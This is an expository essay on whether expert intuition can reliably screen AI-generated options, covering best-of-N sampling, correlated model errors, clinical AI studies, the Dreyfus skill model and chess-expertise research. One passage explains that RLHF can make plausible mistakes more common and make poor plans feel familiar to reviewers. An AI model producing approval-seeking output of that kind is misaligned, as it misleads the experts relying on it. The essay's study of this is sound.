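# How human experts judge AI-generated options and the limits of intuitive expertise

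## What is being asked when an expert judges AI-generated options?

Generative AI systems can produce many versions of a text, program, plan or design from the same request. A person who uses one for skilled work therefore often has to accept some candidates (alternative answers or pieces of work) and reject the rest. Organisations often leave this to someone with long experience, expecting them to see quickly what is wrong with a poor candidate. That expectation rests largely on intuition, a judgement that comes to mind at once, without conscious steps, because the person recognises the situation.

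A doctor with a puzzling patient draws up a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain the findings, and then narrows it down. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested AMIE, a Google language model for diagnostic reasoning, on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. AMIE listed ten diagnoses for each case. The right one was somewhere on the list in 59% of cases and at the top in 29%. A doctor who receives such a list therefore has at least nine wrong diagnoses to rule out, and in about four cases in ten, all ten are wrong. The question is whether the doctor can rely on trained intuition to rule them out.

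### How a tool produces many candidates

A language model builds its answer one small piece of text at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece and, in the usual setting, draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw early on can change the rest of the answer, so one prompt can produce many answers. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the standard way to choose among them, which engineers call best-of-N sampling. They run the model N times independently, score each result with a verifier, and keep the one with the highest score. The verifier is usually another model.

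Coding tools now offer multiple AI-generated attempts at the same task as an ordinary feature. OpenAI's *Command line options*, the reference for its Codex coding agent, lists a setting for one to four attempts at a task. Cursor's *Worktrees* describes a command that gives the same task to several models at once, each in its own copy of the code, and leaves the user to choose the best result.

Research tools also rank the options they generate. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on Google's Gemini models that generates scientific hypotheses and compares them in a tournament. Each hypothesis gets an Elo rating, the points system used in chess. *CytoCoScientist* (2026) describes a similar system for biology, in which a model compares hypotheses in pairs and sends the top four from each round to be tested against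 patient data. Its ratings reflect only the model's preferences among hypotheses in the same round, so the top-rated hypothesis may still be weak if the others are weaker.

Generating more samples raises the chance that at least one is good, but it doesn't identify which one. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples eventually passed 95%, while three automatic methods of choosing an answer stopped improving at around 100 samples. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that without information about quality beyond the fact that a candidate was generated, no number of samples guarantees a selector any advantage. The human expert is supposed to supply that information.

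### Why the candidates share errors

Ten candidates from one model are less independent than ten separate opinions, because they share the same training and prompt and differ only through random sampling. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) took trivia questions that two models had answered wrongly and drew three more answers to each. For one model, all three extra answers repeated the original mistake in different words in four of nine cases; for the other, this happened in two of eight.

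Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the overlap on a larger scale. Each model answered each problem eight times, and Althoubi calculated the probability that two of its wrong answers, picked at random, were the same. If n answers are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular answer a, that probability is the sum of nₐ(nₐ − 1) over each distinct wrong answer, divided by n(n − 1). For example, if all eight answers are wrong, with six giving one answer and two giving another, the probability is (30 + 2)/56, or 0.57. On graduate-level science questions with four options, the probability for an 8-billion-parameter model was 0.65 when it answered directly and 0.77 when it reasoned at length first. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 0.33. The probability was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. Reasoning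 also made the models wrong less often, so the overlap affected fewer problems.

Agreement among candidates is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's sampled answers to a science question of the same kind agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Newer models make far fewer mistakes, but the mistakes still repeat. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that when leading models missed a question on the American law-school admission test, they typically chose the same wrong answer five times out of five.

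Mixing models helps less than one might expect. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put the same questions to 15 models and found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between more accurate models.

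Researchers dispute the size of the effect for open-ended work. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that 25 models often gave near-identical responses to creative prompts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that the paper's similarity threshold also counts 20% to 32% of pairs that express different ideas as similar. Yet when they asked 15 models for metaphors about time, one of the least varied of their twelve topics, 80.5% of the 750 responses compared it to a river. An expert who finds the same claim in eight drafts out of ten should probably count it as closer to one opinion than to eight.

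Human judgement has also shaped the candidates before the expert sees them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. If the raters tend to approve a certain kind of plausible mistake, training makes that mistake more common among the candidates the expert judges.

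### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose a tool gives an engineer ten plans, and later tests show that seven are good and three are poor. The engineer accepts six of the seven good plans and one of the three poor ones.

| | Accepts | Rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plans | 6 | 1 (false rejection) | 7 |
| Poor plans | 1 (false acceptance) | 2 | 3 |

A false acceptance is a poor candidate that the expert accepts, and a false rejection is a good one that the expert rejects. The engineer judged eight of the ten plans correctly, only one more than if the engineer had accepted them all. If the job is to remove bad plans, the relevant measure is the share of bad plans accepted, which was one in three.

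False rejections are easier to overlook because people don't usually follow up on discarded options. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can precede cancer, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* describes clinicians who saw an AI recommendation after making their own diagnosis. They rejected it 104 times, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of those cases. In the other 71, they either rejected a correct suggestion or replaced a wrong one with a different wrong diagnosis.

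All such counts depend on a reference standard, the independent measure of quality used to decide which candidates were good. The standard was the published final diagnosis for AMIE and the later tests for the engineer. A candidate can be good by one standard and poor by another. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), reviewers found that only a small fraction of the machine solutions that reached the correct number had a defensible derivation. An expert who rejected the rest would look too strict if the standard were a correct number, but right if it were a defensible derivation. A new research hypothesis may have no reference standard until someone runs the experiment.

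### One recommendation, a list, or the best of a list

Checking an AI's output can mean at least three different tasks. One is judging a single recommendation, as the clinicians in the middle-ear study did when they formed a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and kept or changed their own. Another is screening a list, where the expert judges each option against a standard and may accept all of them or none. A third is picking the best option, which only requires comparing the options with each other. This always produces a winner, so even an expert who compares perfectly will choose a poor option if all of them are poor.

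Software designers also separate screening from picking. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) describes a system that first discards programs that fail to compile or fail the public tests, then chooses among the rest. The second step is needed because a program can pass every public test and still be wrong.

Skill at one task may not carry over to another. *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists' Diagnostic Performance* compared radiologists with language models on 127 brain tumours, using tissue analysis as the reference standard. The radiologists' first choice was right in 69.3% of cases, compared with 50.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The top three diagnoses that the radiologists listed themselves included the right answer in 80.7% of cases, compared with 85.0% for the model. The models worked from written radiology reports, while the radiologists had only images and basic patient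 details. Still, the radiologists' advantage in putting the right answer first did not extend to including it in a short list.

The format in which options are presented may also affect how experts judge them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, with different kinds of AI advice. When the advice was a single wrong diagnosis with little or no explanation, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases. When the wrong diagnosis was at the top of a ranked list of five, they gave it in 63% to 80%. The model was wrong on only five cases in the single-diagnosis format, and its top-ranked diagnosis was wrong on seven in the list format. These cases may have differed in difficulty, so the format may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is too large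 to assume that results about single recommendations also hold for lists.

### Quality and origin

Judging whether an option is good is different from judging whether a machine made it. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes hints that help readers spot machine-written text by pointing out telltale features of language and structure. A plan can have all or none of these features whether it is sound or disastrous.

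In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), models wrote 20 candidate replies to a message. Researchers then selected the reply that looked most human in style and, separately, the one closest in meaning to what a person had actually answered. The two selections matched 5% to 10% of the time, when chance alone would give 5%. Closeness to one person's reply is a rough measure of quality, but the result suggests that skill at recognizing machine style would be of little use for judging content.

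In practice people mix the two. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, describe a construction manager with fifteen years' experience who watched a language model draft a response to a coordination problem. The manager did not want to use it: "That's not my voice." The manager was objecting to the draft's origin, which leaves open whether it would have solved the problem.

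### What "reliably" could mean

At a minimum, an expert should judge AI-generated options better than a novice does. In the middle-ear study, otology professors who disagreed with the AI accepted its advice 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. The professors were more sceptical, but it is less clear that they were better at judging when to reject the advice. After rejecting it, professors were right in 11 of 26 cases, senior residents in 14 of 30, and junior residents in 8 of 48. In these small samples, the junior residents did worse than the other two groups, but the professors did no better than the senior residents.

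Rousse and Scapini work within Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's theory of skill, in which people move from following rules to acting on intuition. They argue that experts can rely on intuition for familiar work when things go normally, but that evaluating someone else's output, including a machine's, calls for more reflective judgement. If Rousse and Scapini are right, years of fluent practice do not by themselves determine how well an expert will screen AI-generated options.

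A harder test is whether the expert improves on the machine alone. McDuff and colleagues had 20 clinicians work through the AMIE cases, first unaided and then with help. Unaided, their lists contained the right diagnosis 34% of the time. Search engines and reference works raised that to 44%, and AMIE raised it to 52%, still short of the 59% that AMIE achieved by itself. The length of the lists does not explain the shortfall, because AMIE did just as well when the researchers cut its lists to the length of the clinicians' lists. However, the clinicians consulted AMIE by chat, typically with two questions per case, so AMIE may never have shown them some of the diagnoses they missed. The standard also rises as models improve. *Superhuman performance of a large language model* (2024) reports that a later model, OpenAI's o1-preview, included the right diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 cases from the same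 journal series.

Neither comparison shows that an expert is good enough for the stakes. That depends on how much harm each kind of error does and whether a later step will catch it. An engineer who lets through one poor plan in three might be a useful filter for cheap prototypes but an unacceptable one for bridges. When Gottweis and colleagues used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, experts reviewed the suggestions before the laboratory tested any on cells. A useless drug that the experts let through would waste an assay and fail there, but a useful drug they rejected would never be tested.

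## How does the Dreyfus account describe the move from rules to intuition?

Rousse and Scapini base their argument about AI on a theory of skill that began with research on military pilots. In the late 1970s, the US Air Force funded Stuart Dreyfus, an applied mathematician at Berkeley, and his brother Hubert, a philosopher there, to study how people learn to fly. The brothers wanted to explain how a student who starts by following rules comes to respond to situations immediately, without consulting rules. *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980) describes this change in five stages.

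The Dreyfuses' main claim was that beginners rely on abstract rules because they have nothing else, and that experience with particular cases gradually replaces the rules. This reversed a common view of learning, in which people progress from concrete cases to abstract principles. If the Dreyfuses are right, an expert who rejects a bad plan may be drawing on the effects of many past cases, without a checklist the expert could write down.

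The Dreyfus brothers built the model from people's descriptions of becoming skilled. They used an ethnographer's account of learning to improvise jazz, a psychologist's work on how chess players see the board, interviews with pilots, and flight manuals. They distrusted laboratory experiments, which they thought removed the familiar context that skill depends on. Dreyfus (1981), in *Formal Models vs. Human Situational Understanding*, asked readers to test the stages against their own memories of learning. Such memories are much better evidence of what skill feels like than of what produces it.

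### The four mental functions of 1980

The 1980 model describes four mental functions, each of which changes from a primitive form to a sophisticated one at a particular stage.

| Mental function | Primitive form | Sophisticated form | Stage at which it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recollection | Non-situational | Situational | Competence |
| Recognition | Decomposed | Holistic | Proficiency |
| Decision | Analytical | Intuitive | Expertise |
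| Awareness | Monitoring | Absorbed | Mastery |

At first, a student pilot can pick out only things that require no flying experience, such as an instrument reading. Recollection becomes situational when the pilot can recognise meaningful patterns from earlier flights, such as being too high on the approach to landing. Recognition becomes holistic when the pilot takes in the whole situation and some parts stand out as important. Decision becomes intuitive when the situation brings the right action to mind. Awareness becomes absorbed when the pilot stops monitoring their own performance and gives all their attention to flying.

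Each change depends on the ones above it in the table. If the four functions could change in any order, there would be sixteen possible combinations. The fixed order leaves five stages: novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery. It rules out, for example, someone who acts intuitively but still has to piece the situation together from separate facts.

Later versions use different names for the stages. By 1981, Stuart Dreyfus was calling the second stage "advanced beginner" and the third "competent." The new third and fourth stages split the old stage of proficiency, with a competent person choosing what to treat as important and a proficient person simply seeing it. The 1981 table also omitted mastery and the awareness function. *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021) restored mastery as a sixth stage but gave it a new meaning.

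### From novice to expert on a wet curve

Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, and Rousse and Dreyfus both illustrate the later stages with versions of the same example, a driver leaving a motorway on a curved exit ramp in the rain.

A **novice** driver sees features that a non-driver could also identify, such as the number on the speedometer. An instructor supplies rules that link these features to actions, such as shifting into second gear when the needle reaches 10. The rules ignore context, so following this one in a heavily loaded car may stall the engine. A novice who has learned a safe following distance for each speed will keep the same distance on a wet ramp unless another rule mentions rain. Novices may care how the drive turns out, but they have little emotional stake in the choice of action because they can blame the rules if it goes badly.

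An **advanced beginner** also notices what the Dreyfuses call aspects, patterns that people learn to recognise from examples. The sound of an engine racing or straining is an aspect because it cannot be reduced to a list of features. The driver can now follow maxims, which are rules of thumb that make sense only to someone with some experience, such as shifting up when the engine sounds like it is racing. The driver is still detached and still works out each action, but now has more to notice and no way to tell which parts matter, so even a routine drive can feel overwhelming.

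A **competent** driver copes with the overload by choosing a perspective on the situation. Rousse and Scapini describe a perspective as combining a goal, a rough order of steps, an emotional investment in the result, and differences in salience, meaning how strongly each thing stands out as relevant. If the driver's goal is to arrive quickly, traffic lights and slow cars become salient, while the scenery and the open sunroof do not. When it starts to rain, the sunroof becomes relevant again.

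On the ramp, the competent driver considers the speed, the road surface and the distance to other cars, and concludes that they need to slow down. The driver then has to decide whether to ease off the accelerator or brake, and when.

No rule can determine which perspective to take, because situations differ in more ways than anyone could list in advance. The driver therefore feels responsible for the choice, and is relieved after rounding the curve smoothly or shaken after a skid. Dreyfus thinks these emotions are necessary for further progress, because they strengthen perspectives that worked and weaken those that failed. He cites nursing researcher Patricia Benner's finding that student nurses who avoided emotional involvement stopped improving and eventually burned out from tracking so many rules.

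A **proficient** driver no longer has to choose the perspective. Approaching the wet curve, the driver feels physically that the car is going too fast. The driver is involved in the situation up to this point, but then steps back to decide consciously what to do, based on such things as how wet the road is and how close the car behind is. Seeing becomes intuitive before acting does because there are far fewer ways to see a situation than to respond to it, and the driver has not yet learned how each response turns out. Deciding takes time, but a competent driver takes longer because they must also work out whether the car is going too fast.

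An **expert** driver who senses that the car is going too fast lifts off the accelerator and brakes by the right amount, without comparing alternatives. Dreyfus explains this as finer discrimination. The expert distinguishes many kinds of situation where a proficient driver sees only one, and has a response for each. He cites an estimate that an expert chess player can distinguish about 100,000 types of position. The expert is involved throughout and may be unable to explain what prompted the action.

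Rousse and Dreyfus describe **masters** as experts who go beyond what normally works. Masters hold back the response that comes to mind and deliberately try another perspective, usually in practice sessions, accepting that they may perform worse for a while. Rousse and Dreyfus take their examples from sport and music. After deep foam mats made it safe to land on one's back, the high jumper Dick Fosbury developed a new way over the bar and won Olympic gold with it in 1968. Absorption, which defined mastery in the 1980 version, is now a temporary peak of expertise that experts and masters may experience but cannot summon at will.

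The model leaves open whether the early rules disappear or still operate outside awareness. In *The Scope, Limits, and Training Implications of Three Models*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1979) argued that the rules disappear. They pointed out that touch typists cannot remember which finger strikes the letter "b" when they try, and that skilled people perform worse than beginners when they attend to their elementary movements. A year later, they conceded that no argument of principle excludes unconscious rules, though they saw no experimental evidence for them. The typists' failure to remember shows only that the rule is no longer available to conscious thought, which fits either view. On both views, an expert may be right to reject a plan and still be unable to tell colleagues why.

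### What "normally" means

In their 1986 book *Mind over Machine*, the Dreyfus brothers made the model's central claim, that experts "don't solve problems and don't make decisions", but only for when things are proceeding normally. In the 2004 version, Dreyfus wrote more bluntly that the expert "does not even think", though he still allowed that an expert in an unfamiliar situation will calculate as a beginner does.

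Critics including the psychologist Fernand Gobet and the philosopher Barbara Montero have argued that the account leaves too little room for analysis and conscious thought. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet’s (2018) “The Future of Expertise”*, replied that Gobet had overlooked the condition. They said a chess master does calculate, following a sequence of moves to a future position and then judging that position intuitively.

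Limiting the claim to normal situations makes it more plausible but harder to test. If a situation counts as normal only because the expert did not need to deliberate, the claim is true by definition. It is an empirical claim only if normal situations can be identified in another way, such as by how often the expert has met similar situations and learned how they turned out.

Normal situations can still change quickly. Rousse and Dreyfus describe an expert nurse who knows how a particular patient usually responds to treatment. The nurse notices changes in the patient's colour and eyes, or a tremor, recognises that cardiac arrest is close before the monitors register anything, and adjusts the medication and the ventilator. If the patient then responds in an unexpected way, the nurse can switch to a different perspective without deliberately choosing it, which Rousse and Dreyfus call reflexive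 reorientation. This works only if the nurse's experience already includes a perspective that fits.

### How experts deliberate

When no perspective fits, experts fall back on what Rousse and Dreyfus call calculative deliberation. They again see the situation as a collection of separate facts and work through them with rules and maxims, or consciously choose a perspective, as a less skilled person would. This can happen when the situation is entirely new or develops in a way that undermines their initial grasp of it. They usually perform worse, although the effort may help a new intuitive perspective form.

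Changes in equipment, rules or surroundings can make a situation new. A driver used to keeping right has to make a conscious effort to keep left in England. The driver's intuitive response, to keep right, still comes as easily as ever, but it could put the driver in front of oncoming traffic.

In perspectival deliberation, experts start from their intuitive grasp of a situation and try to improve on it. They may do this when the stakes are high and they have time. Sometimes two or more perspectives come to mind, and the expert has to choose between them. A chess player might see a position both as a chance to attack and as a reason to defend. The player imagines the positions that would follow from each and weighs them by risk, urgency and confidence. An expert might also ask someone more experienced.

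At other times only one perspective comes to mind, but the expert feels uneasy about it. Rousse and Dreyfus suggest that the expert can use this unease by focusing on details that seem unimportant from the current perspective. The expert may then see the situation from another perspective, in which those details are central. A chess player who does this may suddenly see the opponent's plan.

Their most dramatic example is the Mann Gulch fire in Montana in August 1949. Wagner Dodge was leading a crew of smokejumpers, firefighters who arrive by air, when a fire they had thought manageable came within 200 yards. He ordered them uphill, but the fire gained on them as they pushed through tall grass. Dodge then set fire to the grass around them and told the crew to lie down in the burned patch. They thought he had lost his mind and did not follow. Dodge survived in the ashes, and thirteen of the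 crew died.

Rousse and Dreyfus propose that Dodge had been vaguely aware of the grass as something that might matter, and that focusing on it let him see it as a means of escape. This is a reconstruction from later accounts of the disaster, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't give it much support. The case also shows a practical difficulty, since Dodge's new perspective made no sense to the people who needed to act on it.

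This kind of deliberation may be common in office and professional work. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) discusses people such as surgeons, teachers and businesspeople, whose cases are rarely entirely new or exactly like an earlier one. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggest that when such people have time to think, they return to rules less often than they ask whether their past experience applies or whether they have overlooked another perspective.

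### Is judging AI output a normal situation?

Rousse and Scapini argue, for two reasons, that expert intuition is not enough for judging AI-generated options. One is that generative AI changes the situations experts encounter. Expert intuition develops through repeated encounters with a field's typical situations, and it needs no deliberation as long as those situations recur. When they change, intuition "loses its grip" and experts have to stop and think. Skilled fields have adapted to new tools before, as tennis players did when rackets became larger and lighter materials replaced wood. Rousse and Scapini think generative AI differs because it lets people with no training produce work that once took years of experience. A polished draft is therefore probably weaker evidence than it used to be that its author understood the problem.

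Their other reason is that evaluating anyone else's work takes judgement and discernment, and they call AI output "exactly such a case". By judgement they mean reflective thought about the details of a particular case, which includes understanding why something is going wrong. Discernment is the part of judgement that distinguishes good work from passable work, and what suits a situation from what merely follows the correct procedure.

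If the problem is novelty, it should shrink as experts gain experience with AI output. Rousse and Scapini describe a stage of "calibration", in which practitioners test the tools on low-stakes work and gradually become fluent with them. If the problem is evaluation, it should be just as serious for an editor reading a person's draft.

That second claim seems too broad. Editors, examiners and code reviewers assess other people's work every day, and nothing in the Dreyfus stages rules out their developing intuition for it. The argument from novelty is stronger, but it applies to some jobs more than others. A radiologist who checks an AI diagnosis is still looking at a familiar kind of scan, whereas the accountant in Rousse and Scapini's main example had to build a reporting system in software she had never used.

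In the Dreyfus account, an expert normally sees one thing to do and does not compare it with alternatives. In a 1981 paper, Dreyfus imagines an expert marketing manager who intuitively decides to launch a product and perhaps checks a few facts afterwards. This manager scores the alternatives only if a superior demands a justification. Choosing among ten plans offered by a tool requires the kind of comparison that such a manager usually skips.

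In perspectival deliberation, experts compare perspectives that have occurred to them. An AI-generated plan does not originate with the expert, who may first have to work out the goal and priorities behind it. Rousse and Scapini add that generating many outputs is so easy that people can become emotionally distant from them. If the Dreyfuses are right about how intuition develops, someone who feels little responsibility for the choice will also learn less from its results.

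### An immediate alarm or a slower method

The account supports two different predictions about what happens when an expert meets a poor AI-generated option.

The optimistic prediction is that an expert will sense at once when something is wrong. Rousse and Scapini say that intuition has a "diagnostic edge", an immediate sense that something is starting to go wrong or that a familiar situation has become new. The Dreyfuses already thought in their 1979 work on pilot emergencies that skilled pilots could notice when their current way of seeing a situation no longer fitted, for example when a landing that had seemed normal could not be brought back into line. If intuition works this way on AI output, an expert could read quickly through ten plans and stop at the ones that felt wrong.

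The other prediction is that intuition gives the expert no guidance, so slower methods are needed. The 1979 report also describes a pilot who realises that the flight is not normal but recognises no familiar pattern. The pilot studies the instruments and reasons from theory to the likely mechanical failure. An expert in the same position with ten AI-generated plans would have to work through each one, and would lose much of the advantage over a competent colleague. In the small middle-ear study, professors had no advantage over senior residents when they rejected the AI's advice. This fits the prediction, but the study did not examine how the doctors reached their decisions.

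An expert could also do both, doubting a plan at first and then checking it carefully. The two predictions matter most for plans that raise no doubt. The absence of doubt is a good reason to accept a plan if the expert's intuition reliably detects problems, but it means very little if that intuition has become unreliable.

The theory gives some reason to doubt that an AI-generated option is sound just because an expert feels no unease about it. Rousse and Dreyfus trace an expert's unease to earlier situations in which a seemingly minor detail turned out to matter. An expert who has never seen a particular kind of machine error lacks that experience and may feel no unease about it, just as the visiting driver in England may feel nothing wrong while turning into the wrong lane.

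Dreyfus argued in 1981 that a manager's sense of familiarity with a situation is the most important guide to whether to rely on a formal model. But that sense can be mistaken. Developers train language models to produce answers that people approve of, so a poor plan may feel as familiar as a good one. An expert who relied on that feeling would accept the poor plan without seeing a need to check it.

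## Does the evidence support the Dreyfus account?

Whether a feeling of familiarity deserves trust depends partly on whether experts work as the Dreyfus brothers describe. Their evidence came mostly from people's own accounts, including interviews with pilots and David Sudnow's record of how patterns of sound changed for him as he learned to improvise jazz at the piano. The brothers adapted Sudnow's findings to learning a foreign language, which they expected more readers to have experienced themselves. For chess, they drew on work by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot.

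Patricia Benner's nursing research later gave the model more direct support. Gobet and Chassy note in *Expertise and Intuition* that she used group interviews, detailed observation and long personal histories to study how nurses develop. But she worked from the Dreyfus model and was suspicious of quantitative methods, so her studies illustrate the stages better than they test them.

### What performers' descriptions can show

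The Dreyfuses distrusted laboratory experiments, following the Gestalt psychologists and the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. On this view, people given a task without its everyday context can only combine separate elements, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that all perception and skill work that way.

The Dreyfuses also cited research on judges setting bail and passing sentence. The judges followed published guidelines in a laboratory, but when researchers watched them unobtrusively in court, the same judges relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers. This is a good argument for observing people at work, but a weaker one for asking them what their work feels like, which is what most of the Dreyfuses' sources had done.

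The Dreyfus brothers did accept experiments that supported their account. In one, 24 people had to decide which items to turn over to check whether a rule had been broken. Seven got it right when the rule concerned letters and numbers on cards, and 22 did when it concerned stamps on sealed envelopes. Familiar content clearly helped, but nobody in the experiment was acquiring a skill, so the results give no evidence about stages of skill acquisition.

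Descriptions like Sudnow's can show that learners often feel a shift from following rules to responding without them. Establishing that the shift happens in five steps would require following many learners over time and checking that the changes come in the predicted order. Gobet and Chassy say that the evidence for stages is poor. They point out that people can be experts in one part of a field and much less fluent in another, and that the Dreyfuses accept this. A stage then describes how someone handles a particular kind of problem, so it is risky to label a whole person an "expert".

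Gobet and Chassy also dispute the idea that learners move from abstract rules to concrete cases. In physics, experts classify problems by their underlying principles, while novices use surface features. Experts also recognise routine problems in seconds, so they seem to improve at both abstract thinking and recognising concrete cases.

People's reports of their own thinking can be wrong too. *Against a “Mindless” Account of Perceptual Expertise*, a philosophical critique of Hubert Dreyfus, cites research in which radiologists' descriptions of how they searched an X-ray often differed from their actual eye movements. If experts misreport where they looked, their sense that they acted without analysis needs independent evidence.

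### Do experts search and analyse?

De Groot asked strong chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. They searched a great deal, working out what would follow from a possible move, including the opponent's replies. Gobet (2018), in *The Future of Expertise*, accused the Dreyfuses of ignoring this earlier work and claiming that experts act purely by intuition, without search or analysis. He called their theory contrary to the data "and indeed common sense".

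Dreyfus and Rousse limited the claim to normal situations. They also replied that Stuart Dreyfus had discussed De Groot in a 1982 paper that warned against generalising from chess. A chess position is complete and objective, so a player can grasp an imagined future position as well as the present one. Decision-makers in other fields may not be able to do this. Dreyfus had also argued that calculation could not be crucial even in chess, because strong masters still play at expert level with ten seconds a move. This shows that masters can play well with little calculation, but they might play better with more.

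Gobet (2018), in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, replied that the theory failed even with this condition. Two of De Groot's three positions might count as unusual, but players also searched in the third, which several of them said resembled positions or openings they knew.

Gobet argued that *Mind over Machine* contradicts itself about unusual situations. In one passage, the Dreyfuses write that an expert's deliberation "does not require calculative problem solving". A few pages later, they describe experts who do calculate and drop to the level of a novice or a competent performer as a result. They do not explain when each description applies.

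Rousse and Dreyfus later distinguished calculative deliberation, which experts use when no perspective fits, from perspectival deliberation, which tests an intuition. This distinction removes the contradiction, but it doesn't account for how De Groot's players handled an ordinary chess position. Rousse and Dreyfus could plausibly reply that the players had an intuitive perspective and were testing it, but a player who tests several lines of play in a familiar position is still solving a problem.

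Rousse and Dreyfus also accept that experience dictates the move in few chess positions. If only those positions count as normal situations, the claim that experts don't deliberate in normal situations covers little of what chess experts do. Gobet seems to have the stronger argument on this point. He and the Dreyfuses still agree that experts see important things quickly, but it remains open how experts do this and how much they gain from analysis.

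### A rival theory of intuition

Gobet and Chassy explain intuition as the recognition of many small patterns. They build on work by William Chase and Herbert Simon, who proposed that experts store knowledge in chunks. A chunk is a group of elements that a person has learned to perceive as one unit, such as a castled king with three pawns in front of it. Some chunks are linked to actions. A chess player may have learned that a certain arrangement of pawns on the king's side makes a bishop sacrifice worth considering, so recognising the pawns brings the sacrifice to mind.

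Chunks that recur often can develop into templates, which have a fixed core and slots for details that vary. In a familiar opening, the core might contain the pawns whose positions rarely vary, with a slot for a knight that may stand on any of several squares. Gobet and Simon implemented much of this theory in a computer program called CHREST. The program adds slots to a chunk once it has at least five elements and at least three of the larger patterns that branch from it share a detail, such as a square or a type of piece.

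In this theory, people learn slowly but use what they have learned quickly. CHREST takes 8 seconds to form a new chunk and 2 seconds to add information to an existing one, but it recognises a chunk in a few hundred milliseconds and fills a template slot in 250 milliseconds. Its visual short-term memory holds only three chunks for experts and novices alike, but an expert's chunks each contain much more information.

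CHREST learns chunks by scanning positions from master games, without anyone selecting the chunks for it. Once it recognises a chunk, it looks at the square where a larger chunk would have its next piece, so the chunks it has learned guide where it looks. Its pauses on each spot averaged 272 milliseconds, compared with 260 for human masters.

The Dreyfuses had objected that a position contains many chunks, each of which might suggest a different move, and that Simon's theory didn't explain how a player chooses between them. They thought experts recognise the position as a whole. Gobet and a colleague responded with a related program, CHUMP, which favours moves that many recognised chunks suggest and that often accompanied those chunks during learning.

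CHUMP played by recognition alone, without looking ahead, and played poorly. It did better in positions that called for general strategic judgement than in tactical ones, where success depends on an exact sequence of moves. Gobet and Chassy conclude that experts alternate between recognition and search. A pattern suggests a move, the player imagines the position that would result, and patterns in that position suggest what to consider next. As a result, the player never considers most of the legal moves.

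Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* gives figures from a mathematical model of this process. When the model had 150,000 chunks, roughly as many as a grandmaster, templates generated 62% of the moves it considered, other chunks 23%, and general rules of thumb 15%. Nobody has measured these proportions in people.

Memory experiments provide better evidence for chunks. After viewing a position from a real game for a few seconds, masters recall it almost perfectly. They also recall slightly more than weaker players when the pieces are placed at random. A random position has no meaningful whole to recognise, but a few small familiar patterns occur in it by chance. The masters' small advantage is therefore hard to explain if experts recognise only whole situations, and CHREST reproduces it.

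Gobet and Chassy also suggest that chunks become linked to emotions, so that a dangerous pattern draws the player's attention, though CHREST does not include this part of their theory. If they are right, an expert's sudden unease about a plan comes from patterns that previously led to trouble, much as Rousse and Dreyfus suppose.

### What happens when chess players have less time

If experts relied almost entirely on recognition, cutting their thinking time should do little harm. Several results fit this prediction. Gobet and Chassy cite an experiment in which a grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of chess problems within ten seconds, while a weak club player solved fewer than 5%. They also report that results in speed chess, at about five seconds a move, share 81% of their variance with ordinary ratings, so the best players at one are usually the best at the other. That would still be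 true if playing faster made everyone worse by a similar amount, so the figure doesn't show that thinking time is unimportant.

*The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) studied the world champion Garry Kasparov in matches against four to eight strong players at once. Kasparov had much less time per move than in a tournament but played only slightly worse.

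In a larger study, the psychologists Chabris and Hearst (2003) compared top grandmasters' games from six years of a tournament in Monaco, some of them played blindfold, with slower games between the same players. They used a computer program to identify blunders, generally defined as moves at least one and a half pawns worse than the program's top move.

| Type of game | Time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
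|---|---|---|
| Classical | About 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | Under 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Blindfold | Similar to rapid | 7.63 |

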